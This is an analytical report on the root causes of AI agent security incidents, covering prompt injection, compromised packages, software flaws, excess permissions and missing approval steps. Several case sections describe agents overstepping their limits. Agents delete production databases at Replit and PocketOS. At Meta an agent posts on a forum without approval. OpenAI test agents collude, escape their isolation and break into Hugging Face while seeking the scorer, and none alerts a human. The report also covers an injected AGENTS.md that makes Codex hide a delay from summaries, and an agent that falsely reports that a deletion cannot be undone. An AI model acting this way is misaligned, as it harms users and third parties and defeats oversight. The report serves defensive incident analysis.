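Correcting the code would fully protect the computer from this command, but it wouldn't prevent every harm, because Alice would still receive the attacker's text. If the model ignored hostile text instead, the coding error would remain, and a user who asked for a message containing a semicolon might trigger it by accident. The file in shared storage is another software weakness, which MobA avoids by sending screenshots straight to the computer.

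The supply-chain label fits less well, because the hostile app was not a component of the agent system. The case is also a demonstration, with no known victim. Zhang, Xie and colleagues blame, among other things, the frameworks' everyday use of a debugging tool meant for developers. This cause is broader than the faulty line of code, and removing it would require a different way for agents to control phones.

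### Laboratory rates and deployed products

The chance that a deployed agent causes harm in a given session depends on three things:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{exposure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{success})$$

These experiments mainly estimate how often an attack works once an agent meets hostile content. Suppose one session in 10,000 meets such content, the attack works half the time, and one in five successful attacks causes a loss. A laboratory would report a success rate of 50%, but only one session in 100,000 would end in a loss.

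The middle term may also differ in a real product, because most of the experiments used open frameworks or models without a company's filters, account limits and approval steps. Zhang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that commercial agents may have defences they could not test. Small samples add uncertainty. Deivasigamani and colleagues ran each configuration only five times, and warn that settings left over from earlier runs may have affected later ones.

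Laboratory figures can also be too low. Zhang, Li and colleagues counted a trigger image as successful only if the model produced the exact web address they had chosen. An agent that opened a slightly different page on the same hostile site counted as safe. In one setup that Deivasigamani and colleagues tested, hidden text led the agent to begin an unauthorised action in four of five runs. Only two runs counted as successful attacks, because the others stopped before reporting the build number.

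If an investigator already knows that the agent met hostile content, how often agents meet such content matters less than how often that content succeeds against that agent. Jin and colleagues tested the same Gemini-based agent on the same screens and measured a success rate of 7% with fixed templates and 85% with messages revised over repeated attempts. A published rate for "Gemini" could therefore make the same suspected cause look unlikely or almost certain, depending on which kind of attack was tested.

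## Case reports of compromised components and ordinary software flaws

Most of the hostile content described so far came from outside the agent system. An attacker can also tamper with a component the system trusts or exploit an error in the system's ordinary code. In many of these cases, the model makes no wrong decision.

### Hostile code and hostile text

Agents depend on components that other people write and update. An attacker can put malicious text in any of these components, and some can also carry malicious code.

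| Component | What it is | Hostile code | Hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | A library of code from a public registry | Steals passwords during installation | Documentation that tells the agent to run a command |
| MCP server | A program that offers tools to agents | Copies the data that passes through it | Instructions mixed into a tool's results |
| Skill | A folder of instructions, often with scripts, for one kind of task | A harmful script | Extra instructions |
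| Rule file | A project's standing instructions for agents | None, since it contains only text | Orders that redirect the agent's work |
| Tool description | Text that tells the model when and how to call a tool | None, since it contains only text | An unwanted step added to each call |

Hostile text, unlike hostile code, works only if the model follows it. The model is more likely to follow text in a trusted component than text in a stranger's email, because an agent is supposed to follow its project's rule file.

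### postmark-mcp

Postmark, which sends email for other companies' software, had written an MCP server so that agents could use its service, but had not published it on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Someone else copied the code and published it there as "postmark-mcp". The security company Koi, which disclosed the attack in September 2025, counted fifteen clean versions. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that put the publisher's address in the BCC field of every email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record from Google's open-source security team, also dates the hostile behaviour to that version.

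The model made an ordinary call to send an email, the server's code added the hidden recipient, and the model received confirmation that the email had gone out. The attack did not deceive the model, so a model that resisted every injection would have leaked the same emails. Koi's complaint that an assistant will follow a tool's instruction to copy everything to a random address describes a different attack, one that uses a hostile tool description.

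A confirmation step would not have helped either, because the model's tool call did not contain the hidden recipient. Over-permission is also a weak explanation, since an email tool must be able to send email. Supply-chain compromise is therefore the only one of the five labels that fits well.

The amount of email the attacker received is much less certain. Koi cited 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, each by a different organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that the package had 1,643 downloads in total. Koi also wrote of a tool that can be legitimate "for months" before it turns hostile. The Hacker News reports that the publisher uploaded the package on 15 September, and according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*,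 the hostile version followed on 17 September, so the clean period lasted only about two days. Some of the downloads may have been of clean versions.

Koi, which sells a product that blocks such packages, calls its own figures a guess. Neither Koi nor Postmark names a victim. The code shows what would happen to any email sent through version 1.0.16, but finding out what users lost would require their mail logs.

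Users who pinned version 1.0.15 would have avoided the hidden copies but still trusted an impostor. Checking Postmark's own list of official tools would have prevented both problems.

### The LiteLLM backdoor

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many providers. Many agent frameworks and MCP servers include it, so a developer may have it installed without knowing. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The companies reported the following sequence of events.

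1. Attackers exploited a badly configured workflow at Trivy, a security scanner, and stole an access token. Akamai (2026) dates the theft to about three weeks before 19 March, when the attackers used the token.
2. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without fixing its version. The compromised scanner could read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which the system kept in environment variables.
3. The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process.
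4. In 1.82.7, the hostile code ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. In 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, including during installation.
5. The code collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. Where it found access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together, it also tried to install a backdoor on each machine.

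FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, found the attack because a mistake in the malware made each Python process it started launch another, until the machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM. FutureSearch first suspected a runaway loop in Claude Code, and finding the malware took 27 minutes. An investigator who stopped at the first explanation would have wrongly blamed Claude Code.

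#### How long and how many

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a total exposure of 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads for the two compromised LiteLLM versions. The widely repeated figure of nearly 47,000 downloads is too low. It comes from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, which counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes and stated that PyPI quarantined both versions at 11:25. LiteLLM's own accounts also give a shorter exposure, of about 40 minutes.

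PyPI controls the registry, so it is the best source for its own actions. Its timeline also fits FutureSearch's earlier log. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is 11:58 if counted from the first version. FutureSearch recorded that it downloaded a fresh infected copy at 11:58 and emailed PyPI. It could not have downloaded that copy if the quarantine had begun at 11:25.

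The difference matters when checking for an infection, because a company that searched only the first 46 minutes of its installation records would miss a copy installed at noon. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the shorter exposure time but uses a safer window, from 10:39 to 16:00, for its advice.

Not every download infected a machine, because version 1.82.7 did nothing unless the machine loaded the proxy server. FutureSearch's best estimate of infections is 23,142, the number of times version 1.82.8 was installed through pip, Python's standard installer, in the first 46 minutes. It inferred this from how the file works, and one automated system may account for many of the installations. The harm included FutureSearch's machine crashing and LiteLLM losing control of its publishing credentials.

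#### Where the cause lies

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name three contributing factors in *Security Townhall Updates*: the company used one shared environment for every stage of its build, kept long-lived credentials there, and ran a security scanner without pinning its version. A scanner does not need to publish software, so the second and third steps of the attack depended on excessive permissions. Those permissions belonged to ordinary build software rather than to an agent, but the fix is to remove them, as it would be for an assistant's unneeded send function.

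FutureSearch argues that Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces long-lived credentials with short-lived ones, would have prevented the attack. This claim may be too strong, because the compromised scanner was already running inside the build system and might have misused a short-lived credential immediately. LiteLLM also plans to separate the stages of its build.

For LiteLLM's users, the obvious cause was accepting whatever version was newest. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM allowed a compromised version. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation with fixed versions, were unaffected. The comparison is useful because both groups used the same library on the same day.

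PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", in which the installer ignores any version less than, say, three days old. That would have blocked both LiteLLM versions. It might not have stopped postmark-mcp, because OSV published its warning nine days after the hostile version appeared. A cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes unless users make an exception for them.

### The AGENTS.md dispute

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex read a rule file called AGENTS.md for instructions about a project. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows how a hostile package can take control of an agent by rewriting this file. The company's red team wrote a small program that used a hostile library to print "Hello, World!", and asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI".

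1. The library checked for a setting that identifies Codex's environment, so it would stay inactive on most developers' own computers.
2. It wrote a new AGENTS.md, which ordered the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program, ignore the user's request and keep the delay out of every summary.
3. Codex added the delay and left the greeting unchanged. It also added a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the delay.
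4. The summary of the pull request, the proposed change that colleagues review, omitted the delay.

This attack combines a supply-chain compromise with a prompt injection. NVIDIA reported it to OpenAI in July 2025. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI concluded in August that the attack was not significantly riskier than any other compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment" but argues that agents add a new dimension to supply-chain risk.

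If Codex had ignored the file, the library could still have caused a five-minute delay by pausing inside its own function, which the program calls every time it runs. It could probably also have edited the program directly, since it could write to the project's folder. OpenAI is right about this particular harm, because the attacker did not need the agent to cause it.

NVIDIA's position is stronger where the agent can do something the library cannot. The team had switched off the agent's internet access, but the pull request still carried the hostile change out of the isolated environment. The pull request arrived as the agent's work, with a summary that matched the user's request. NVIDIA suggests that attackers could use this route to run code in the automatic checks that follow a pull request, and those checks may have their own credentials. The delay would also remain in the program after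 someone removed the library.

The demonstration does not measure this extra risk. NVIDIA reports no success rate, did not compare the attack with a library that edits the program itself, and did not test human reviewers. The delay was still visible in the code, so a reviewer would miss it only by relying on the summary or reading carelessly. When OpenAI asked about this, NVIDIA replied that manual review has limits, which is true but doesn't establish how often reviewers would miss the delay.

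OpenAI's reply depended on the attacker needing a compromised package, but a later attack did not need one. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that the security firm Novee started from an untrusted GitHub issue, a public comment on a project. Because the agent's workflow could write to AGENTS.md, the attacker's instructions persisted from one stage to the next. OpenAI then separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted input.

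Novee's attack makes protecting the rule file worthwhile, because someone who can only post a public comment gains a great deal by controlling an agent that can change the code. The attack does not refute OpenAI's answer to NVIDIA, since a package that already runs code gives an attacker much more power to start with than a comment does.

### A flaw that needs no decision by the model

Some agent applications, such as early versions of Claude Desktop, could connect only to MCP servers on the user's own computer. A program called mcp-remote connects them to remote servers. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote that let a hostile server run commands on the user's computer.

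When mcp-remote connects to a server, the server may require a login and supply the address of the login page. mcp-remote opens that address in a browser. On Windows it did this through PowerShell, a command interpreter that runs anything written inside `$( )`. A hostile server could therefore send `a:$(command)` as the address, and the computer would run the command. The command would run during the connection, which begins when the user restarts Claude Desktop, so the attack did not require the user to type a prompt or the model to choose a tool.

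GCVE (2025) classifies the cause as operating system command injection (CWE-78), and its July 2025 record lists no known exploitation. According to JFrog, users can prevent the attack by installing version 0.1.16 or by connecting only to trusted servers over an encrypted connection. The second option is less reliable because it leaves the flaw in place and an attacker could compromise a trusted server.

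Attackers can exploit the same flaw through different entry points. In one of JFrog's scenarios, the user connects to a malicious or hijacked server, which is close to a supply-chain compromise. In the other, the server is legitimate but the connection is unencrypted, and an attacker on the local network changes the reply. "Command injection in mcp-remote" is the correct cause for both incidents, because "malicious MCP server" would be wrong for the second.

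### A flaw that the model's output triggers

MS-Agent, a framework for building agents, includes a tool that runs shell commands after checking them against a list of forbidden patterns. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) warns that an attacker can get around this list. For example, a hostile document that the agent summarises can cause the model to produce a command that passes the check and gives the attacker control of the computer.

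CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, attributes CVE-2026-2256 to software that does not sufficiently check commands before running them, and describes prompt injection as the attacker's route. Catalogues classify the flaw differently. Lutra Security's *Command injection vulnerability in ModelScope's ms-agent* (2026) gives CWE-94, code injection, while GCVE includes CWE-77, command injection. Both categories concern the handling of commands rather than the model.

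That is sensible, because MS-Agent's developers can change the check but cannot make every model immune to injection. Still, calling this a software flaw without mentioning the injection would be misleading. Unlike mcp-remote, the tool exists to run commands that a model chooses, so an injected instruction might misuse a permitted command even if the filter were perfect. CERT/CC therefore also recommends strict lists of allowed commands, an isolated environment and minimal privileges. It received no statement or patch from the vendor.

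A flaw in LangChain, a library for building agents, was easier to define. LangChain marks its own saved objects with the key `lc`. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) attributes the flaw to two functions that failed to escape this key when it appeared in ordinary data, so the software later treated an attacker's data as a LangChain object. LangChain has patched the flaw. The correct behaviour was clear because saved objects and user data have no reason to look alike. Deciding which shell commands an agent should run, by contrast, requires knowing its task.

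### Root causes in 221 vulnerabilities

In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues examined 221 vulnerabilities in 50 popular open-source agent applications. They collected the vulnerabilities from MITRE's vulnerability database, the projects' advisories and public bug reports, then sorted them by location and root cause.

| Location | Number | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|
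| User interface | 95 | Missing checks on privileges (34), unchecked paths to files and other resources (33), conventional web flaws (28) |
| Tools | 68 | Unfiltered model output passed to a tool (52), unfiltered user input passed to a tool (15) |
| Presentation | 29 | Hostile scripts that run in the user's browser without the model's involvement (25) |
| Document retrieval | 12 | Untrusted files (9) |
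| Parser for model output | 7 | Errors that particular outputs trigger |
| Prompt management | 5 | Unsafe user input in prompt templates (3) |
| Model | 3 | Untrusted model settings (2) |
| Outside the application | 2 | Not applicable |

The 95 vulnerabilities in the user interface are the kinds of error found in any web application, such as letting a user open someone else's files, rather than cases of UI injection. Shen and colleagues classify only 82 of the 221 vulnerabilities (37%) as specific to agents, meaning that an attack has to involve the model, its prompts or document retrieval. A security engineer would recognize the other 63% without having worked with language models.

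The most common single cause was passing unfiltered model output to a tool, which accounted for 52 of the 221 cases. These vulnerabilities were also harder to fix than the rest. After an attempted repair, 24 of the 52 (46%) remained exploitable, compared with 19 of the other 169 (11%).

PALChain, a part of LangChain, ran Python code written by a model. LangChain's developers blocked dangerous commands, but researchers found a way around the block, and the developers extended it. After several rounds of this, the developers accepted that such a filter could not guarantee safety and moved PALChain to a package marked experimental. MS-Agent's list of forbidden patterns has the same weakness.

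These percentages describe reported flaws in code, not incidents. The data would not include a hostile package such as postmark-mcp, or the contract leak, in which every tool worked as designed. Popular open-source projects may also get more scrutiny than a company's private agent. The study is good evidence that investigators should check for conventional errors, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of real attacks begins with a prompt.

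Advisories also assign causes inconsistently. Shen and colleagues found 58 different CWE numbers on the 221 vulnerabilities, some overlapping and some wrong. They relabelled every vulnerability by hand and concluded that one flaw recorded as missing authorisation was code injection. Counting causes from the published numbers alone would reproduce such mistakes.

Developers also disagree about whose fault a flaw is. LlamaIndex, another library for agents, has a tool that turns a user's question into a database command. A user could tell it to ignore the instructions and drop a table, and the tool would delete the table. One of LlamaIndex's developers replied that "there will ALWAYS be exploits" in such a tool and that those who build on it must use it safely. The reply is partly fair, because the tool's developers can't know which commands a particular business wants to allow. Whoever installs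 the tool can at least connect it through a read-only account.

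## Case reports of excess permission and missing approval

A read-only account would also have prevented the best-known loss caused by an agent without an attacker. In such cases nobody planted an instruction or tampered with a component, so the investigator has to establish what the agent's credentials allowed and whether it needed approval to act.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

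The agent had a standing rule against changes, but its task seemed to require a database change, and it had credentials for the production database. Wang and colleagues add that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. Nothing made the agent wait for Lemkin's answer. The table applies the counterfactual test to each condition.

| Condition | Change | Would the change have prevented the loss? |
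|---|---|---|
| Shared database | Give development its own database | Yes, because the same commands would have destroyed only test data |
| Production credentials | Give the agent read-only access to live data | Yes, but with a shared database this would also have stopped ordinary development |
| No confirmation step | Hold destructive commands until the user agrees | Yes, if the user read the request and refused |
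| Code freeze stated only in words | Have software reject changes during a freeze | Yes, whatever the model decided |

The weakness was that the freeze existed only as an instruction to the model, so it worked only if the model followed it. Lifting the freeze would not have saved the data.

Lemkin had told the agent many times to make no changes without permission, so he would probably have refused a confirmation request if it had made clear that the command would delete live data.

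One of the first two repairs depends on the other. An administrator can't withdraw the agent's credentials until the databases are separated, because the agent needs to write to the live database while development runs on it. Replit's fixes included that separation and safer rollback, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident, moving the tests to a temporary database was enough to protect the live records.

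Rollback could have limited the loss but not prevented the deletion. The agent told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion, and Lemkin seems to have believed it. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's guide described a rollback that covers database changes. An agent's account of its own mistake is therefore poor evidence, and can make the harm worse if the user gives up on recovering the data.

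Both labels fit this case. The agent was over-permissioned because it could alter live data, which it did not need to do for development work during a freeze. Approval was also missing in the strict sense, because Lemkin had explicitly required it.

### PocketOS and the token for web domains

PocketOS makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental companies. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call to Railway, which hosted the data, deleted both the database and the backups stored at the same level.

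The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used a token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token could be used to delete volumes, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*. PocketOS says that it had created the token to manage web domains, and that Railway's software deleted the volume without requiring confirmation.

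This is a clearer case of over-permission than Replit's, because nobody who wants a token for managing web domains would choose to let it delete storage. If the token had covered only domains, Railway would have refused the call whatever the model decided or a user approved, so a confirmation step would not have been needed to prevent this deletion.

A confirmation step in the editor might have prevented this deletion, but the token would still have given the same permissions to anyone else who found it. Keeping the backups elsewhere would have made recovery easier but would not have stopped the deletion. PocketOS eventually recovered its data.

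The Verge warns that some details come from the chatbot's explanation, which Crane presents as a written confession. A model asked to explain its actions will give a plausible answer whether or not it is accurate. The finding of excess permission does not depend on that answer, since Railway or PocketOS can check what the token allowed.

### Power to act and the need for agreement

Over-permission means an agent can take actions that should be impossible, while missing approval means it can take actions without the agreement they should require. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately, by how many outcomes a system can bring about and how many parties must take part in each.

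In one example, a bank's case handler without access to payments can't compensate a client. Giving the handler direct access adds that power, and the handler can then use it alone. If the bank also requires a payment reviewer, the power remains but is divided, so the handler and the reviewer must both take part.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 configurations of three coding agents against 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file. When OpenAI's Codex was set to ask for approval, it could produce 597 of these outcomes, 279 of them only with the user's approval. In full-access mode, it could produce all 599 without approval. Switching to full access therefore adds only two outcomes but removes the user's chance to refuse 279 others.

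If an agent in full-access mode destroyed a file, "too many permissions" could be a misleading finding, because the cautious mode might have allowed the same deletion once the user agreed. By contrast, the planning mode in Google's Gemini CLI is a permissions fix. It removes the command line, which cuts the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76, and most of the removed outcomes no longer need an approval rule.

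A mode's name does not indicate which kind of change the mode makes. In OpenCode, the third agent, the planning and building modes could produce the same 537 outcomes, all without involving the user. These figures cover what each configuration makes possible, so they don't measure how often an agent does harm or whether a user would refuse.

An investigator can choose between "excess permission" and "missing approval" by asking whether the task ever requires the permission. If it doesn't, removing the permission makes approval unnecessary, but a permission the task does require can only be controlled through approval. At Replit, a separate database for development would end the need to approve ordinary development commands. But someone eventually has to change the live database, and an agent with that job needs write access, so its requests should still require approval.

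### The Meta forum post

In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to an internal incident report that The Information saw. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* reports that only the engineer should have seen the answer. An employee followed the incorrect advice and widened access to internal data.

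The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* reports that sensitive company and user data was open to unauthorised employees for nearly two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but told reporters that nobody had mishandled user data. The two accounts can both be true, because employees could have had access to the data without mishandling it.

Missing approval accurately describes the post, but it explains the exposure less well. If the tool had shown the engineer a draft and asked before posting it, the engineer would have seen where the answer would be posted. But noticing that the answer was wrong might have required the analysis the engineer had handed to the agent, so a busy engineer could easily have approved it.

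Over-permission also fits, since an agent asked only to analyse a question does not need to be able to post. If Meta had removed the agent's ability to post, the engineer would have had to copy the answer into the forum, and doing so would have been the approval. Here too, one repair makes the other unnecessary, though the wrong advice might still have reached the forum.

Particle News' *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1* reports that, according to Meta's spokesperson, the agent took no technical action beyond posting, and changes made by people caused the exposure. An employee did take the last step, but presumably would not have made the change without the post. Requiring a second person to review any widening of access would have been a more direct safeguard than checking forum posts, and would also protect against bad advice from a human colleague.

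### The AWS dispute

Press reports and Amazon disagreed about what caused a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the outage lasted 13 hours. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes one of the newspaper's sources as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

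Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event had affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon said in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action.

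These accounts are compatible. The press described the agent's decision, while Amazon described the excess permissions that let it take effect. Both causes pass the counterfactual test. With narrower permissions, Kiro could not have deleted the environment, and if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair, the excess permissions would have done no harm that day.

Amazon made a stronger claim when it called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence", arguing that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo answers that a person could have made this error, but an agent did. Amazon's argument shows only that this kind of outage can happen without an agent, not that an engineer is at least as likely as an agent to delete a working environment. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing whether they are would require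 error rates for people and agents that do similar work with similar access.

AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access after the incident, according to The Decoder. This change is consistent with both accounts. Peer review is an approval step, which would have been an odd choice if excess permission were the whole problem. But it also protects against a human engineer's mistake, which fits Amazon's explanation.

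Kiro requests approval by default, so the engineer may have approved the deletion, turned approval requests off, or worked under a configuration that made them unnecessary. "User error" could cover all three, but the first calls for clearer requests and the other two for limits on who can turn requests off.

The parties also disagree about a second outage. A senior employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two. The Stack quotes Amazon as calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", while The Decoder reports Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both replies might fit an incident inside Amazon that no customer noticed, but a catalogue should not list the second incident as a confirmed AWS outage.

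### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model. It suggested that the attacker had either jailbroken a commercial model or used an unrestricted open one. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and had been taking an internal test.

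The test, ExploitGym, requires agents to exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the instructions required each agent to use only one specified flaw, and that an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve that way.

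Agents with impossible tasks in an OpenAI test began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software, then entered Hugging Face's systems using exposed credentials and flaws in its dataset processing. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions and concluded that no human directed the individual steps. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared connected to such tests, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

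Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. METR could read the agents' reasoning and thinks most wanted to learn how the test was scored. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model sorted these reasons, and METR warns that the model may have made errors. If METR is right, keeping the solutions off Hugging Face would have removed only part of the motive.

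Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and other agents were already taking part. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did.

The jailbreak label fits badly, because no user tried to get around OpenAI's rules. OpenAI had lowered its own safeguards. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), calls this a human decision and objects to saying that an AI went rogue. He has a fair point about the safeguards, and METR thinks the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions. But Cools also says the system followed its instructions, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the agents knew they were exceeding them.

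Prompt injection is a closer match for the agents that joined late, since they received assignments from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. But only 25 of the 100 agents gave such an assignment or a division of labour as a reason, and the senders were pursuing the same goal as the recipients, not attacking them. Prompt injection also doesn't explain why the first agents began to cheat. UI injection fits no better, because no hostile page or screen started the incident. The supply-chain label doesn't fit because nobody had altered the weak component before the agents exploited it.

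SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the incident "emergent excessive agency", which suggests over-permission. That description fits Hugging Face's own accounts better than the access OpenAI gave the agents. OpenAI's permissions were fairly narrow. The agents could install packages but had no direct internet connection, and they gained further access by exploiting flaws. Hugging Face's timeline lists overly broad access and long-lived credentials among the weaknesses that the agents used.

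People had approved the test. In late June, agents had gained administrator access to the same package software, and on 4 July their heavy traffic caused an outage. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations, replaced the installation and approved a restart on 7 July. That approval could not cover a break-in that nobody foresaw. Requiring permission for each attack would also have been pointless, since OpenAI had no authority to approve a break-in at another company. The fix is stronger isolation that makes such a break-in impossible.

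None of these labels therefore explains why the agents attacked. Software flaws let them out of one company and into another, but the models chose to use forbidden means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that the company first treated the incident mainly as a security issue and later attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Hugging Face called the dataset flaws the "root vulnerability", and it could fix them without knowing why the agents attacked.

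### When an approval step exists but fails

An agent can ask for approval and still do harm if the user agrees without understanding the request. This can happen partly because there are so many requests. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini CLI's default mode requires the user's confirmation for 473 of its 552 possible outcomes. The figure counts kinds of outcome, not requests per day, but an agent that edits files and runs commands for hours could interrupt its user constantly.

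Users can reduce the interruptions by changing modes. Gemini's automatic editing mode cuts them from 473 to 382, and its most permissive mode, Yolo, cuts them to seven. An investigator who reads only the product's documentation would learn that it has an approval step, but not whether that step was switched on during the incident.

Vague wording is a different fault, and it can occur even when software writes the approval request from the actual tool call, as Microsoft recommends. If Railway had asked PocketOS to confirm the deletion of a volume and shown only its ID number, the user might not have known that the volume held the live database and the backups. A useful request would have said that the deletion would remove both.

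Approval given out of habit is harder to detect, because a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If an engineer receives 1,000 requests in a month and one would delete live data, accepting them all without reading gives an acceptance rate of 100%, and reading them all and refusing only the dangerous one gives 99.9%. An employer could learn more by inserting harmless test requests that ought to be refused and measuring how often people refuse them.

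Under some approval rules, silence also counts as consent. The agents in the Hugging Face incident developed their own system of vetoes, and METR describes one agent that announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. Its peers were unlikely to meet that deadline. The same system worked in another case, when an agent asked before emailing a dataset's owner, waited for an answer and dropped the idea after a veto.

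Wang and colleagues found that user confirmation eliminated the harm in their replications, but that result may not hold for a user who has already answered dozens of requests that day. Narrower permissions can make approval more reliable by reducing the number of requests. If a development agent can't reach live data, nobody has to approve its routine database commands, and a request to change the live site is more likely to get the user's attention.

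## What incident catalogues count

A single case report cannot show how common its cause is, so researchers have begun to collect reports in catalogues and label the cause of each. Two of these catalogues cover many kinds of agent. Kumar and colleagues released the Agent Incident Registry in September 2026. In November, Wang and colleagues released the catalogue behind ROGUE-AI, a project that also tests reported causes by experiment. The totals in both catalogues depend heavily on who publishes reports and on the rules for labelling them.

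### Admission to the Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability databases, company disclosures, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They required a supporting quotation for every record and set aside another 52 leads for which they could not open a source.

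A record can cover one user's loss or a whole campaign. By this rule, the LiteLLM backdoor counts once, despite its 119,000 downloads.

The registry's most useful feature is that it keeps realized harm apart from the way an event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, attempted attack or misuse seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
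| Vulnerability that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

A real party suffered harm in 38% of the records, but that share mostly reflects the mix of sources. If researchers had published half as many vulnerabilities and demonstrations, the share would have been about 53%, even though the agents would have been no more dangerous.

The mix of sources can also create false patterns. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 8% of those about simple assistants involved realized harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because 76 of the 83 assistant records are vulnerabilities or demonstrations, while 33 of the 59 records about autonomous agents are attacks or failures in actual use. Among failures with no attacker, all four involving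 assistants caused harm, as did 13 of the 16 involving autonomous agents.

### Causes that the registry cannot count

Kumar and colleagues sort the ways an incident can begin into eight families: indirect prompt injection, direct prompt injection, malicious component, conventional vulnerability, misuse, physical environment, autonomous action with no adversary, and other. The "other" family holds 113 records, almost a quarter of the total.

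Kumar and colleagues also assign codes from OWASP's agentic list. The 451 records within that list's scope carry 964 codes, and 350 have more than one, so adding up the codes would count the average incident more than twice. They assigned the codes for 175 records using rules alone, and they warn against using the counts to estimate how common each category is.

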